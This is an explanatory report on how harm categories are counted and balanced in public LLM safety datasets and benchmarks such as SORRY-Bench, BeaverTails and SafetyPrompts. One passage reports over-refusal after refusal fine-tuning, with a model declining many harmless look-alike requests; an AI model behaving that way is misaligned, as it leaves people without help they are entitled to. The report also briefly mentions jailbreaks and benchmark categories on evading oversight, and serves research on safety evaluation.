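# Harm-category imbalance in public LLM safety datasets

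## What are harm categories in a safety dataset, and when are they imbalanced?

A safety dataset is a collection of prompts, often with responses or labels, that researchers and companies use to train a large language model (LLM, the kind of system behind ChatGPT) to behave safely, or to test whether it does. Dataset builders usually sort the items into harm categories, such as fraud, hate speech, self-harm and privacy violation. Public safety datasets contain many examples of some harms and few of others, which is usually called category imbalance.

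Researchers define "safety" differently. *SafetyPrompts* (Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues, 2024) reviewed 144 openly downloadable text datasets and defined safety broadly to include social bias, toxic language, malicious instructions, harmful advice, sycophancy, moral values and jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* (2026) distinguishes content safety (such as hate, self-harm and extremism), adversarial safety (whether a trick can make a model produce such content) and agentic safety (concerning models that act through tools and might commit fraud or leak data). Harm categories come mostly from work on content and adversarial safety.

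### How developers use the data

The simplest training item pairs a harmful request with the reply the developers want. Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on chosen examples, makes the model more likely to give similar replies. Refusal training is fine-tuning that teaches a model to decline harmful requests.

*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) analyzes such replies, most of which consist of a stock refusal ("Sorry, but I can't help with that request") and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. Kim and Kim fine-tuned four open models on 256 of these items mixed with 1,024 ordinary instructions. Afterwards, one of the models, Llama-3.1-8B, complied with 2% of the harmful requests in AdvBench, a public test set. It also showed heavy over-refusal (declining harmless requests that resemble harmful ones), complying with only 39% of the safe look-alike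 questions in another test set, XSTest. When Kim and Kim removed the stock refusal and trained on the rationale alone, compliance with the safe questions rose to 71%. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on AdvBench but rose from 2% to 6% on another test set. The number and topic of the harmful requests were the same in both training runs, so the difference came from the wording of the replies alone.

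*From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI used to train its models to either comply or refuse, based on the user's apparent intent. For GPT-5, it based the reward on the output instead. One grader scores a reply for safety and another for helpfulness, each from 0 to 1, and the reward is the product of the two, so a reply that scores 0 for safety gets no reward however helpful it is. Every safety prompt belongs to a category, such as "Illicit Wrongdoing", "Erotic" or "Privacy", and each category has its own written specification of what makes an output unsafe. A category with few prompts would give the model little practice with its specification.

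Preference training needs a different kind of data. A preference dataset holds pairs of responses to the same prompt, with a label for the one that annotators preferred. Ji, Hong and colleagues (2025), in *PKU-SafeRLHF*, give the example of a user who asks for the most effective poisons. One response begins to comply and the other declines. Their annotators judge helpfulness and harmlessness separately, so they mark the complying response as more helpful and the refusal as safer. The developers then fit a reward model, which assigns a score R to any response. If x is the prompt, y_w the preferred response and y_l the other, the model takes the probability of that preference to be

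p(y_w preferred to y_l) = σ(R(y_w, x) − R(y_l, x)),

where σ is the logistic function, which turns any difference in scores into a number between 0 and 1. A second model, the cost model, learns harmfulness in a similar way from the safety judgements. Reinforcement learning then pushes the LLM towards responses that score well on reward and low on cost. The whole procedure goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. A popular shortcut, direct preference optimisation (DPO), trains the LLM on the pairs and skips the separate reward model.

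Preference pairs can be made without humans writing or judging them. In an experiment in *QA-LIGN* (2025), the preferred response to each harmful prompt came from a safety-tuned Llama model and the rejected one from an uncensored version of it. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes a pipeline that uses one set of safety prompts twice. The model first trains on fixed replies to the prompts. It then samples several new answers to each prompt, an automatic judge labels them, and the model trains on the resulting pairs with DPO. Both stages therefore have the same mix of harms as the original prompts.

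A benchmark is a set of prompts intended only for testing models. Most public safety datasets are benchmarks. Of the 144 that Röttger and colleagues reviewed, 112 were for evaluation, and only six consisted of good example conversations made for training. For *SORRY-Bench*, a typical benchmark, Xie, Qi and colleagues (2024) wrote or adapted 440 unsafe instructions and counted how often each model fulfilled them. A reply counts as fulfilment if it gives substantial help with the request, even if it opens with an apology or a warning, and as refusal otherwise.

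Imbalance in training data may leave a model poorly trained on the rare harms, though whether it does has to be tested. In a benchmark, imbalance always distorts the overall score, because the score is an average that gives the largest categories the most weight. Suppose a benchmark has 90 fraud prompts and 10 self-harm prompts, and a model refuses all the fraud prompts and fulfils all the self-harm prompts. Its fulfilment rate is 10%, but the same behaviour would give a rate of 50% if the benchmark had equal numbers of each.

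The same project can contain both imbalanced and balanced data. *BeaverTails* (Ji, Liu and colleagues, 2023) released a large set of labelled question-answer pairs, spread unevenly across harm categories, and used it to train reward and cost models and a separate guard model that classifies text as safe or unsafe. To compare LLMs, it used 140 prompts spread evenly across the 14 categories.

### One request, three taxonomies

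A harm taxonomy is the full list of harm categories that a dataset or an audit uses. Some taxonomies are flat lists and others have levels. The AIR-Bench taxonomy has several levels, and the part reproduced in *Evaluating LLM Safety Under Repeated Inference via Accelerated Prompt Stress Testing* (2026) lists "Disempowering Workers" and "Unfair Market Practices" under "Economic Harm". SORRY-Bench has 44 categories in four broad domains. Xie and colleagues created them by merging the taxonomies of ten earlier datasets, splitting up vague headings such as "illegal activities", and having GPT-4 assign the earlier datasets' prompts to the new categories. Four of them then read the prompts that fit no category and revised the list, repeating the process until none of them saw a need for further changes.

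There is no single natural way to divide harms into categories, and the count for each category depends on the taxonomy used. For example, a user might ask for an email that poses as a bank to trick the recipient into giving up a password. This phishing request falls into different categories under the published definitions of three well-known datasets.

| Dataset | Categories | What carries the label | Where the phishing request goes |
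|---|---|---|---|
| BeaverTails | 14 | The question and answer together; several labels allowed | "Financial Crime, Property Crime, Theft", perhaps also "Non-Violent Unethical Behavior" or "Privacy Violation" |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | 19 | The question and answer together; several labels allowed | "Cybercrime", perhaps also "Economic Crime" |
| SORRY-Bench | 44 | The prompt alone; one label | "Fraud, Scams, and Deception", which names phishing as its example |

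Among SORRY-Bench, BeaverTails and PKU-SafeRLHF, only SORRY-Bench has categories that let an auditor count fraud examples directly. BeaverTails puts phishing emails in the same category as pickpocketing and tax evasion, and PKU-SafeRLHF splits online and offline fraud into different categories.

The unit of labelling matters as much as the list of categories. In BeaverTails, annotators judge the answer in light of the question, so a phishing request that was firmly refused counts as a safe pair and has no harm category. The category counts therefore depend partly on which requests Alpaca-7B, the small model that produced the answers, complied with. *HarmProfile* (Ma, Wu and colleagues, 2026) sorts only harmful outputs, obtained from 23 recent models, into 15 categories and 57 subcategories. An audit that mixes shares of prompts with shares of outputs is comparing different quantities.

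Phishing also seems to fit PKU-SafeRLHF's "Mental Manipulation" category, which covers covert, deceptive strategies that influence a person's decisions for the manipulator's benefit. However, annotators rarely combined this label with Cybercrime, and Ji, Hong and colleagues report a correlation of −0.296 between the two. BeaverTails has no manipulation category, so a count of its categories would show no manipulation even if many of its prompts involved it. Self-harm has a category in BeaverTails and in SORRY-Bench but none in PKU-SafeRLHF. The boundaries of privacy also differ between datasets. SORRY-Bench's example of "Harassment" is a request for ways to secretly record or monitor other people, which would count as a privacy violation in PKU-SafeRLHF, where the definition includes illegal tracking and surveillance.

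### What people mean by imbalance

In its most familiar sense, imbalance means that some categories have more examples than others. Ji, Liu and colleagues say that "Child Abuse" and "Animal Abuse" are underrepresented in their own dataset compared with violence. Auditors measure this kind of imbalance with statistics such as the ratio of the largest category to the smallest.

Counts can also be uneven within a category. A fraud category of a thousand prompts might hold 950 phishing emails and very little on investment scams or fake charities, and a table of category totals would not show it. Few datasets control for this. CatQA does, with 11 categories that each have five subcategories of ten questions, according to *SafeSteer* (2025). A dataset can also be balanced at one level and imbalanced at another. SORRY-Bench has exactly ten prompts in each of its 44 categories, but 19 of those categories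 belong to the domain of crimes and torts and only five to hate speech, so the first domain has 190 prompts and the second has 50.

Some papers use "balance" to mean the ratio of safe to unsafe items, which is separate from the balance among harm categories. A dataset could have a perfect ratio of safe to unsafe items even if every unsafe item were about drugs. The safe-to-unsafe ratio mainly affects over-refusal. *How I Aligned Your Model* explains that, without added general instructions, its safety data would pair short task requests almost only with refusals, and a model could easily learn to refuse such requests. *DT-Guard* (2026), which covers the training of a guard model, handles the two kinds of balance in different steps. It sets the ratio of safe, unsafe and borderline samples at about 5.5 to 4 to 0.5, and separately samples across nine risk types so that the common ones don't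 dominate.

A category can also have thin content, with enough items but ones that are alike, shallow or far from the way the harm really occurs. Raw size is a poor guide to this. BeaverTails has an advertised total of 333,963 labelled question-answer pairs, but this counts pairs more than once because several annotators labelled each one. There are 99,734 distinct pairs, which come from 16,851 distinct prompts. Templates also inflate counts. Röttger and colleagues cite HolisticBias, a bias dataset with 459,800 test cases made from 26 sentence templates and about 600 descriptive terms.

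Sensible design choices can also leave some harms thinly covered. Xie and colleagues left out ambiguous prompts because a model can often answer them safely, which would make a test of refusal harder to interpret. The rule suits the benchmark's purpose, but it tends to exclude cases in which the danger is unclear, such as a person who hints at despair and asks for nothing in particular. For BeaverTails, Ji, Liu and colleagues took most of their questions from a red-teaming dataset, a record of people trying to draw harmful output from a model, and kept only the first question of each conversation. The average prompt is under 14 words long. Such prompts can hardly represent a manipulator who gains someone's trust over twenty messages, however many prompts each category contains.

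In the rest of this report, harm-category imbalance means uneven counts between categories, uneven counts within them, or thin content. It does not include the ratio of safe to unsafe items.

### The common claim, and what it is relative to

Public safety datasets are commonly said to contain too much violence, hate and explicit crime, and too little about manipulation, privacy and self-harm. This claim combines at least six statements about six harms, and some could easily be true while others are false. Parts of it appear in recent work. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026) urges funders to pay for datasets on scams, coercion and grooming, and argues that almost none exist outside a few languages, but it reports hardly any new measurements. Xie and colleagues measured ten earlier datasets and found self-harm and personal-data violations underrepresented, which fits the claim.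 However, the overrepresented topics they name are hacking, fraud, sexual content and social stereotypes, not violence.

A dataset is imbalanced only relative to some reference mix of categories. Xie and colleagues use equal shares as the reference, but the mix of harms in real use is very different. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) draws on harmful prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a large collection of real conversations with chatbots, and reports that they cluster heavily in hate, sexual content and child sexual exploitation. A dataset with a great deal of hate speech is therefore skewed compared with equal shares, but might be about right compared with those conversations. Frequency in real use is not clearly the better reference, since a rare harm can be grave, but it changes what a score means. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) points out that a 1% failure rate in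 a common category leads to far more harmful replies in practice than the same rate in a rare one.

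## What do the large catalogues of safety datasets count?

Researchers have published several large catalogues of safety datasets. These sort datasets or benchmarks by purpose, by how well people understand the risk, or by area of harm. Only the sorting by area of harm bears directly on the claim that violence, hate and explicit crime crowd out other harms, and the main survey that uses it dates from October 2023.

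### SafetyPrompts

Röttger and colleagues began their catalogue, SafetyPrompts, with 44 datasets they knew from earlier work. They put the list on a website in January 2024, advertised it on Twitter and Reddit, and asked for additions, which brought in another 51. They then followed references in these datasets' papers to find other datasets, and did the same for each new one. This snowball search added 49, for a total of 144 datasets with a cutoff of 17 December 2024.

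They decided against an ordinary keyword search because terms like "language model", "safety" and "dataset" return thousands of results on Google Scholar and still miss collections of toxic conversations or tests for bias that never mention safety. But the results of their own method depend on who saw the posts and on which datasets other researchers cite, so a little-known dataset on, say, financial abuse could easily be absent. The team acknowledge that they have probably missed some relevant datasets.

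The review assigned each dataset a single purpose. The table shows the later counts next to those from the review's first version, which was released in April 2024 with a cutoff of 1 March.

| Purpose | What the datasets deal with | March 2024 | December 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad safety | Several aspects of safety at once, as in HarmBench | 33 | 53 |
| Bias | Bias against social groups | 26 | 33 |
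| Narrow safety | One aspect of safety, such as physical safety or sycophancy | 18 | 25 |
| Value alignment | Ethical, moral or social behaviour | 17 | 23 |
| Other | Chat moderation, prompt-hacking competitions | 8 | 10 |
| Total | | 102 | 144 |

Broad safety accounts for 20 of the 42 datasets added to the total. Bias is the largest single-subject group, and it used to make up a larger share. Of the 24 datasets released between 2018 and 2021, 13 tested for bias, and 12 of those covered gender. More specialised datasets came later. In the first two months of 2024, six of the 15 new datasets covered one specific aspect of safety, such as whether a model follows rules or reasons sensibly about privacy.

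Most of the data is in English. In the first version, 88 of the 102 datasets were in English only and six were in Chinese only, and the collection spanned 19 languages. The later list includes datasets in Arabic, Hindi and Korean, but Röttger and colleagues still call the lack of non-English data the most apparent gap. Their other main concern is realism. They argue that the growing interest in jailbreaks may suit the study of sophisticated attackers but misses vulnerable people who use a chatbot without bad intent. Neither gap is specific to one harm, although the second probably affects data on self-harm more than data on fraud.

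Röttger and colleagues also checked which datasets developers use. They took the top 50 entries as of July 2024 on Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard based on users' votes. These entries covered 29 model releases, 16 of which came with at least some quantitative safety results. Developers reported results on only 14 open safety datasets, six of which were used for just one release. The most popular was TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common falsehoods and was used for eight releases. BBQ, a test of social bias, was used for six. AnthropicRedTeam, a collection of varied attacks, and ToxiGen and RealToxicityPrompts, two tests of toxic text, were used for three each. Nine popular benchmark suites, which bundle many tests together, were just as inconsistent, drawing on 26 open safety datasets, 17 of which appeared in only one suite.

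Weighting the catalogue by use would therefore put falsehoods, social bias and toxic text at the top. None of the five most popular datasets is devoted to violence, crime, manipulation, privacy or self-harm. This is some evidence that developers paid more attention to toxicity and bias than to other harms, but it comes from a small number of releases in mid-2024 and covers only the tests developers chose to report. It also does not show the mix of prompts inside AnthropicRedTeam, the one broad collection among the five.

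### Why the totals do not reveal the mix of harms

Röttger and colleagues filled in 23 fields for every dataset, covering its purpose, the format and number of its entries, who or what created them, where to download them, the licence and the publication. There is no field for harm category. The free-text tags for purpose could name a harm, but the number of entries is given only for the whole dataset. If a dataset had tags for both hate and privacy, its record would not show how many entries covered each.

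The problem is worst in the broad-safety group, because these datasets cover several harms by definition. If each of the 53 datasets held 1,000 prompts, the group would contain 31,800 prompts about violence at 600 per dataset, and 2,650 at 50 per dataset. The table above would be the same in both cases. The 25 narrow datasets each have one subject, but all are labelled "narrow safety", so the count doesn't separate a privacy dataset from one about physical safety.

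Counting datasets also gives small and large ones equal weight. In the first version, the smallest dataset was ControversialInstructions, with 40 prompts that ask a model for hate speech. The largest was HackAPrompt, with 601,757 prompts from a public prompt-hacking competition, about 15,000 times as many.

Adding up the entries would not solve this. The unit varies between datasets, so the sum would mix single prompts with conversations and sentence fragments. Datasets also borrow from each other, as BeaverTails did, so the sum would count many questions twice. Templated sentences would far outnumber handwritten entries, and half of the 26 bias datasets in the first version used templates.

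Bias and hate speech are related, but datasets usually test them differently. BBQ tests whether a model relies on stereotypes when it answers questions about people, and DiscrimEval tests whether it treats people differently when it makes decisions about them. A prompt that asks for a racist pamphlet tests whether the model refuses. The 33 bias datasets therefore show that researchers have put a lot of work into bias, but they aren't evidence that hate is overrepresented in refusal datasets.

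The catalogue is also of limited use for studying training, because most of its datasets are for evaluation. It cannot show what the leading companies train on. Even for testing, 11 of the 16 releases with safety results used undisclosed proprietary data, and three of those 11 reported results on no other data.

The published counts are therefore consistent with a large surplus of violent prompts, a shortage, or neither. Determining which is true requires classifying the prompts themselves, as Xie and colleagues did for ten earlier datasets.

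### 210 benchmarks, sorted by known and unknown risk

*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* covers more benchmarks than SafetyPrompts covers datasets. It reports a "pronounced imbalance" in what those benchmarks test, but the imbalance is unrelated to harm categories.

The reviewers searched a preprint server and the proceedings of machine learning, language processing and AI ethics conferences for papers whose title or abstract contained "benchmark" and at least one of a list of other terms. They then removed irrelevant papers by hand. They read the remaining benchmarks in batches until new ones stopped adding to their understanding of how benchmarks work, which happened after 160, and continued to 210 to make sure. Two reviewers coded ten items as a trial and compared their labels. After that, one person coded each benchmark, a second checked the result, and they settled disagreements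 by discussion. The reviewers advise readers to treat the exact counts as indicative.

Their categories come from the Rumsfeld matrix, which classifies risks by whether people are aware of them and whether they understand them.

| Category | Aware? | Understood? | Benchmarks | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known knowns | Yes | Yes | 170 | ToxiGen, which measures toxic text with established prompts |
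| Known unknowns | Yes | No | 33 | GPTFuzz, which searches for new jailbreaks |
| Unknown knowns | No | Yes | 5 | CARNOVEL, which tests models on data unlike their training data |
| Unknown unknowns | No | No | 2 | LLMArena, which brought out unexpected behaviour among interacting agents |

The 170 benchmarks in the top row, 81% of the total, use triggers fixed in advance to test for a risk that researchers have already documented. A benchmark's row doesn't depend on which harms it covers or how evenly it covers them, so the 81% would be the same if every benchmark in the review had a perfectly even mix of harms. A benchmark of 500 fixed requests for help with self-harm would go in the top row, as would one of 500 fixed requests for help with murder. The row includes SORRY-Bench, which covers its harm categories evenly, BeaverTails, which covers them unevenly, and ConfAIde, which covers only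 privacy. HarmBench also consists of harmful requests, but it counts as a known unknown.

The figure does matter for thin content, because a fixed list of prompts can only contain the versions of a harm that its makers thought of. Other results from the same coding also suggest thin content. Of the 210 benchmarks, 186 use fixed data and 143 test the model with a single isolated exchange, which is a poor test for harms that build up over a conversation, such as emotional dependence.

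*How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* also reports that only 72 benchmarks, or 34%, state which risks they leave out. The paper sometimes calls these risks "uncover", but its coding notes make clear that it means risks not covered. Some of the other 138 benchmarks got partial credit for a vague or incomplete statement. The figure measures documentation, so a benchmark with a glaring gap passes if its paper mentions the gap. The omissions that count include technical ones, such as possible data contamination, where a model may have seen the test items in training. Admitting that categories are uneven does not count. BeaverTails does so and still fails, presumably because a small category is not an excluded one.

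Sorting the 210 benchmarks by harm would give a distorted count, because the search terms include "bias", "fairness" and "privacy" but not "hate", "violence", "fraud", "manipulation" or "self-harm". General terms such as "safety" would pick up many benchmarks on the omitted subjects, but a paper about self-harm would have to match one of those general terms to be included, while a paper about privacy would not. The review also extends beyond language models, to tests of fairness in medicine and of systems that answer questions about images. It overlaps heavily with SafetyPrompts, so the two catalogues are not independent evidence about the field.

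### Surveys by area of harm

The closest thing to a count by harm is older. Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues (2023), in *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems*, collected the safety evaluations that they and their reviewers at the time knew of up to 10 October 2023. They worked at Google DeepMind, and they included any evaluation that someone had already applied to a generative AI system. An evaluation could be a dataset with a metric, but it could also be a red-teaming exercise or a study of how people use a system. They sorted each one into six areas of harm:

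- representation and toxicity, which includes hateful content
- misinformation
- information and safety, where a system reveals private or hazardous information
- malicious use, such as fraud
- human autonomy and integrity, where a system undermines people's control over their own choices
- socioeconomic and environmental harm

Evaluations were especially scarce for information and safety, for autonomy and integrity, and for socioeconomic and environmental harm. This gives the common claim some support, because privacy belongs to the information area and manipulation belongs at least partly to the autonomy area. Weidinger and colleagues give the example of an AI system that becomes a person's trusted partner and uses the relationship to nudge them into unsafe behaviour. However, this covers only manipulation by the system. A request for help manipulating someone else would more naturally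 fall under malicious use.

The survey is much less helpful on the rest of the claim. Neither self-harm nor violence has its own area. Privacy shares an area with hazardous information such as weapons recipes, so a shortage there might be a shortage of either. Hate shares an area with stereotyping. Weidinger and colleagues found 83 evaluations of representation harms, but their coverage was uneven. Of the 83, 17% dealt with bias about binary gender and occupation, and several of the discrimination benchmarks considered only gender or skin colour, ignoring disability, age, religion, nationality and class.

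Weidinger and colleagues point out that an area with many evaluations may still be poorly covered, since they may all test the same thing, whereas nobody can test for a harm that has no evaluations. By this reasoning, the survey is better evidence that privacy and manipulation were neglected in 2023 than that bias was well covered.

It also reflects the field as it stood in 2023. Its scope includes images, audio and video, although 75% of the evaluations it found were of text output. Privacy benchmarks have been added since, including ConfAIde, which appears in both SafetyPrompts and the review of 210 benchmarks. These few additions make the gap smaller, but they don't show whether general safety datasets contain enough privacy prompts.

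Several of the same researchers returned to the subject a year later in *Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024). The paper describes a "context gap", meaning that most safety evaluations examine the model alone and ignore the setting in which people use it. Adding prompts in the neglected categories would not close this gap. The same reply about diet pills could be harmless to one person and dangerous to someone with an eating disorder, and a test that contains only the question can't distinguish between them.

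## How is coverage of a harm taxonomy measured?

To measure the mix of harms in a dataset, auditors choose a taxonomy, remove duplicate prompts, assign each remaining prompt to a category, examine those that fit no category, and count the prompts in each category. They then compare the counts with a reference distribution, the mix they would regard as balanced. Choices made at each step can change the result.

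### The mapping method

A dataset can be described using its own categories, but comparing several datasets requires a shared taxonomy. *Language-Specific Gaps in AI Safety Training Datasets* compares safety data in Hausa, Swahili and French using six categories: hate speech, harassment, self-harm, extremism, sexual content and misinformation. Some of the datasets have very different labels, such as a scale from derogatory to exclusionary to dangerous speech, so fitting them into the six categories requires judgement. One Swahili resource, a test of whether AI agents commit fraud or leak personal data, fits none of the six.

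The choice of taxonomy can make a balanced dataset look imbalanced. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* takes prompts from SORRY-Bench, which is balanced across its own 44 categories, and sorts them into the 14 categories of Meta's guard model, Llama Guard 3. An even spread of SORRY-Bench's 440 prompts would put about 31 in each category, but four categories, including privacy and child sexual exploitation, had fewer than ten.

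Auditors remove duplicates because copies raise a category's count without adding anything new. *Intent Laundering* (2026) measured the similarity among prompts within two popular test sets, AdvBench and HarmBench. In AdvBench, over 45% of prompts were near-identical at a similarity threshold of 0.95. At a looser threshold of 0.85, only about 11% were unique, compared with nearly 94% in an equally large sample of GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. HarmBench had much less duplication, at 16% for the looser threshold. The number of AdvBench prompts left to count therefore depends heavily on the threshold.

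Duplicates also occur across datasets. *A Reproducible, License-Aware Distillation Recipe for CPU-Deployable Safety Classification* (Cruz Filho, Neves and colleagues, 2026) describes merging 24 public datasets to train small guard models. The recipe finds exact copies by computing a hash of every prompt, which is a short code derived from its text. An optional second check, MinHash, finds near-copies by estimating how much two texts overlap. If a prompt appears in both the training and the test data, the recipe keeps only the test copy. An audit of the whole field should likewise count a shared prompt once, but an audit that compares two datasets should count it in both.

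People, an LLM or a guard model can label the examples. *Aegis2.0* (2025), a dataset for training guard models, has 29,048 examples labelled by people. The majority label was "Unsafe" for 15,012 of them, "Safe" for 10,196 and "Needs Caution" for 3,840, so counting the last group as harmful would make the harmful part about a quarter larger. The paper charts the harm categories in two ways. One chart counts each unsafe example under the category that most annotators chose, with ties broken at random, and the other counts every category that at least one annotator chose. The majority chart leaves out categories with fewer than 150 examples, so judging the imbalance from it would miss the rarest harms.

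Some prompts fit no category. Cruz Filho and colleagues could not place 441 of their 6,802 test prompts. Of these, 24 were about elections, which their taxonomy deliberately leaves out, and 417 came from a dataset whose categories did not correspond to any of theirs. They reported the number and left these prompts out of the scoring. Leftover prompts are worth reading before discarding them, since they may show that the taxonomy lacks a category. Xie and colleagues used such prompts to revise their category list for SORRY-Bench.

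### Measures of balance

Suppose an audit of 1,000 harmful prompts finds 400 about fraud, 300 about hate, 200 about violence, 80 about privacy and 20 about self-harm. In the table below, n_i is the number of prompts in category i, N is the total, K is the number of categories, and p_i is the share of category i. The last two columns show the same prompts under different taxonomies. One merges violence, privacy and self-harm into a single category, "harm to individuals". The other keeps all five categories and adds a sixth, manipulation, which has no prompts.

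| Measure | Calculation | Five categories | Last three merged | Empty sixth added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Category share | p_i = n_i / N | 40%, 30%, 20%, 8%, 2% | 40%, 30%, 30% | 40%, 30%, 20%, 8%, 2%, 0% |
| Imbalance ratio | largest n_i / smallest n_i | 20 | 1.3 | undefined |
| Normalised entropy | −(sum of p_i × ln p_i) / ln K | 0.83 | 0.99 | 0.74 |
| Coverage at m = 50 | fraction of categories with at least 50 prompts | 80% | 100% | 67% |
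| Total variation distance from equal shares | half the sum of the absolute differences between p_i and 1/K | 0.30 | 0.07 | 0.40 |

The imbalance ratio is easy to understand but depends only on the largest and smallest categories. It would still be 20 if the three middle categories had 20 prompts each, and it is undefined when a category is empty.

Normalised entropy takes every category into account. For the five categories, the entropy is 1.33 out of a maximum of ln 5, or 1.61, which gives a normalised value of 0.83. This can look close to balanced even though self-harm has only a fiftieth of the prompts, because entropy gives little weight to very small categories. It should therefore not be the only measure in an audit of neglected harms.

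Entropy can also guide the construction of a dataset. *Automated Safety Benchmarking* (2026) describes a system that builds safety tests for models that handle both images and text. For each candidate item, the system calculates how much adding the item would change the entropy of the selection, divided by ln K. It also favours items that differ in meaning from those already chosen, because balanced counts alone would not prevent a category from filling with near-copies.

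Coverage depends on m, the minimum number of prompts a category needs to count as covered. All five categories are covered at m = 10, but only three are at m = 100. A sensible minimum depends on the purpose. If a benchmark has 20 self-harm prompts, one changed answer moves a model's self-harm score by five percentage points, which is too coarse for comparing similar models.

Total variation distance is the share of prompts that would have to change category for a dataset to match a reference distribution. In a dataset of 1,000 prompts, a distance of 0.30 means 300 would have to change. The reference can be uniform, with a share of 1/K for each of K categories, or any other distribution, such as the mix of harms in real conversations.

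The dataset is clearly imbalanced when its prompts are sorted into five categories. When the same prompts are sorted into three, as in the merged column, it is almost perfectly balanced by every measure, even though only 20 of them are about self-harm. Normalised entropy does not correct for this, because dividing by ln K adjusts only for the number of categories. Two audits are comparable only if they use the same taxonomy at the same level of detail.

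Some datasets, such as BeaverTails, allow several labels per item. The category shares can then add up to more than 100%, so neither entropy nor total variation distance works as defined. An auditor has to either pick one main category for each item or calculate shares of labels instead of items. The two methods can give different results if one harm, such as privacy violation, mostly appears alongside others.

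Dataset makers sometimes report other statistics. *KZ-SafetyPrompts* (2026), a Kazakh test set of 5,717 prompts in 11 categories, reports a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation of the category counts divided by their mean) of 3.45%, compared with about 70% for the invented dataset above. Its largest category has 562 prompts and its smallest has 506. However, the prompts average only six words, which leaves little room for context.

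### Bench-2-CoP: a large audit with an LLM judge

*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) applied the mapping method to 194,955 benchmark questions. Its taxonomy comes from the Code of Practice that accompanies the European Union's AI Act, and lists 13 capabilities, such as manipulating or deceiving people, and nine propensities, such as a tendency to hallucinate (present false information as fact). These are traits of a model, whereas the harm categories in most safety datasets are topics of harmful requests.

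The audit covers five benchmarks that OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Google commonly report in their public documents, excluding tests of pure coding or mathematics. These are MMLU (115,700 exam questions in 57 subjects), BBQ (58,492 questions), CommonsenseQA (10,962), Big Bench Hard (6,511 difficult reasoning questions) and TruthfulQA (790). The audit also includes the 2,500 expert questions of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE). Only BBQ and TruthfulQA were designed as safety tests, and together they hold 30% of the questions. Because the audit mostly covers general capability tests, it has little bearing on datasets that teach or test refusal.

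Prandi and colleagues used an LLM to label the questions and checked its labels against human ones. Researchers with expertise in AI safety, ethics and regulation labelled a sample of 597 questions. More than one researcher labelled a fifth of the sample so that the team could measure their agreement, and they settled disagreements by discussion. The team then compared three LLMs' labels with the researchers' using Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Gemini 2.5 Flash agreed most closely with the researchers, with a kappa of 0.75 for capabilities and 0.82 for propensities, but it missed about a quarter of their capability labels.

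These figures mostly describe the common categories. The team sampled each benchmark roughly in proportion to its size, taking at least 30 questions from each, and did not try to include every category. The judge found only 31 questions on offensive hacking in the whole collection, so a sample of 597 would most likely contain none. How well the judge recognises rare categories is therefore unknown, although the audit's most striking findings concern them.

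Prandi and colleagues report both raw counts and averages across benchmarks. For the averages, they calculated a category's share within each of the six benchmarks and took the mean, so that TruthfulQA counts as much as MMLU.

| Category | Questions | Share of all questions | Average share per benchmark |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tendency to hallucinate | 104,640 | 53.7% | 61.6% |
| Discriminatory bias | 56,249 | 28.9% | 17.2% |
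| Lack of performance reliability | 36,258 | 18.6% | 31.2% |
| Tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways | 1,857 | 1.0% | 12.4% |
| Manipulating, persuading or deceiving | 642 | 0.3% | 0.9% |

Bias falls from second place to third when benchmarks count equally, because nearly all the bias questions come from BBQ. Harmful use of capabilities moves up, because the judge gave this label to 1,852 of the 2,500 HLE questions (74%) and to almost no questions elsewhere. With six benchmarks weighted equally, HLE alone adds about 12 percentage points to the category's share. Prandi and colleagues conclude that the risk is a high priority in HLE, but a labelling fault seems at least as likely, since HLE consists of expert exam questions. The judge also marked 1,852 HLE questions as tests of hallucination and 1,855 as tests of reliability, which suggests that it applied the same group of labels to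 most of the benchmark.

Other large counts have similar problems, some of which Prandi and colleagues acknowledge. Most of the hallucination questions are MMLU exam questions, included because a wrong answer to a factual question counts as a hallucination. The 9,502 questions on handling images, sound and other media are mostly text questions that describe something visual.

Five of the 22 categories received no questions, including evading human oversight and self-replication. Coverage is therefore 77% at m = 1, and it falls to 55% at m = 100 and 27% at m = 1,000. Prandi and colleagues argue that the empty categories would remain empty even with a fair amount of labelling error. This is plausible because none of the six benchmarks was designed to test whether a model can evade oversight.

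Measured coverage of manipulation depends heavily on the level of detail. As a single capability, manipulation accounts for 0.3% of the questions. The Code of Practice also names "harmful manipulation" as a broad systemic risk. Prandi and colleagues decided that hallucination, bias, handling of multiple media and misalignment (acting against human intentions) contribute to that risk along with manipulation itself, and arrived at a coverage of 88.2%. They added the five categories' counts and divided by the number of questions, which counts a question twice if it has two of the labels. Most of the 88.2% consists of exam questions and tests of stereotyping, so the 0.3% figure is more useful to someone looking for data on manipulation.

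### Clustering prompts by similarity

An alternative is to have a computer group similar prompts and then name the groups, which avoids translating each dataset's labels into a single set. *Surfacing Semantic Orthogonality Across Model Safety Benchmarks* (Bennion, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) applies this method to five open datasets: Aegis 2.0, WildGuardMix, BeaverTails, AILuminate and a privacy-related dataset from the company GretelAI.

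The researchers first removed prompts of extreme length and set a minimum sample of 1,635 prompts per dataset. An embedding model, MiniLM, converted each prompt into a long list of numbers, with similar lists for texts of similar meaning. The UMAP method then compressed each list to two numbers, which gave the prompt a position on a flat map. The k-means algorithm divided the map into a chosen number of clusters, assigning each prompt to the cluster with the nearest centre.

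The number of clusters was a choice too. Bennion and colleagues used the silhouette score, which compares a prompt's average distance a to the other prompts in its own cluster with its average distance b to those in the nearest other cluster:

s = (b − a) / max(a, b).

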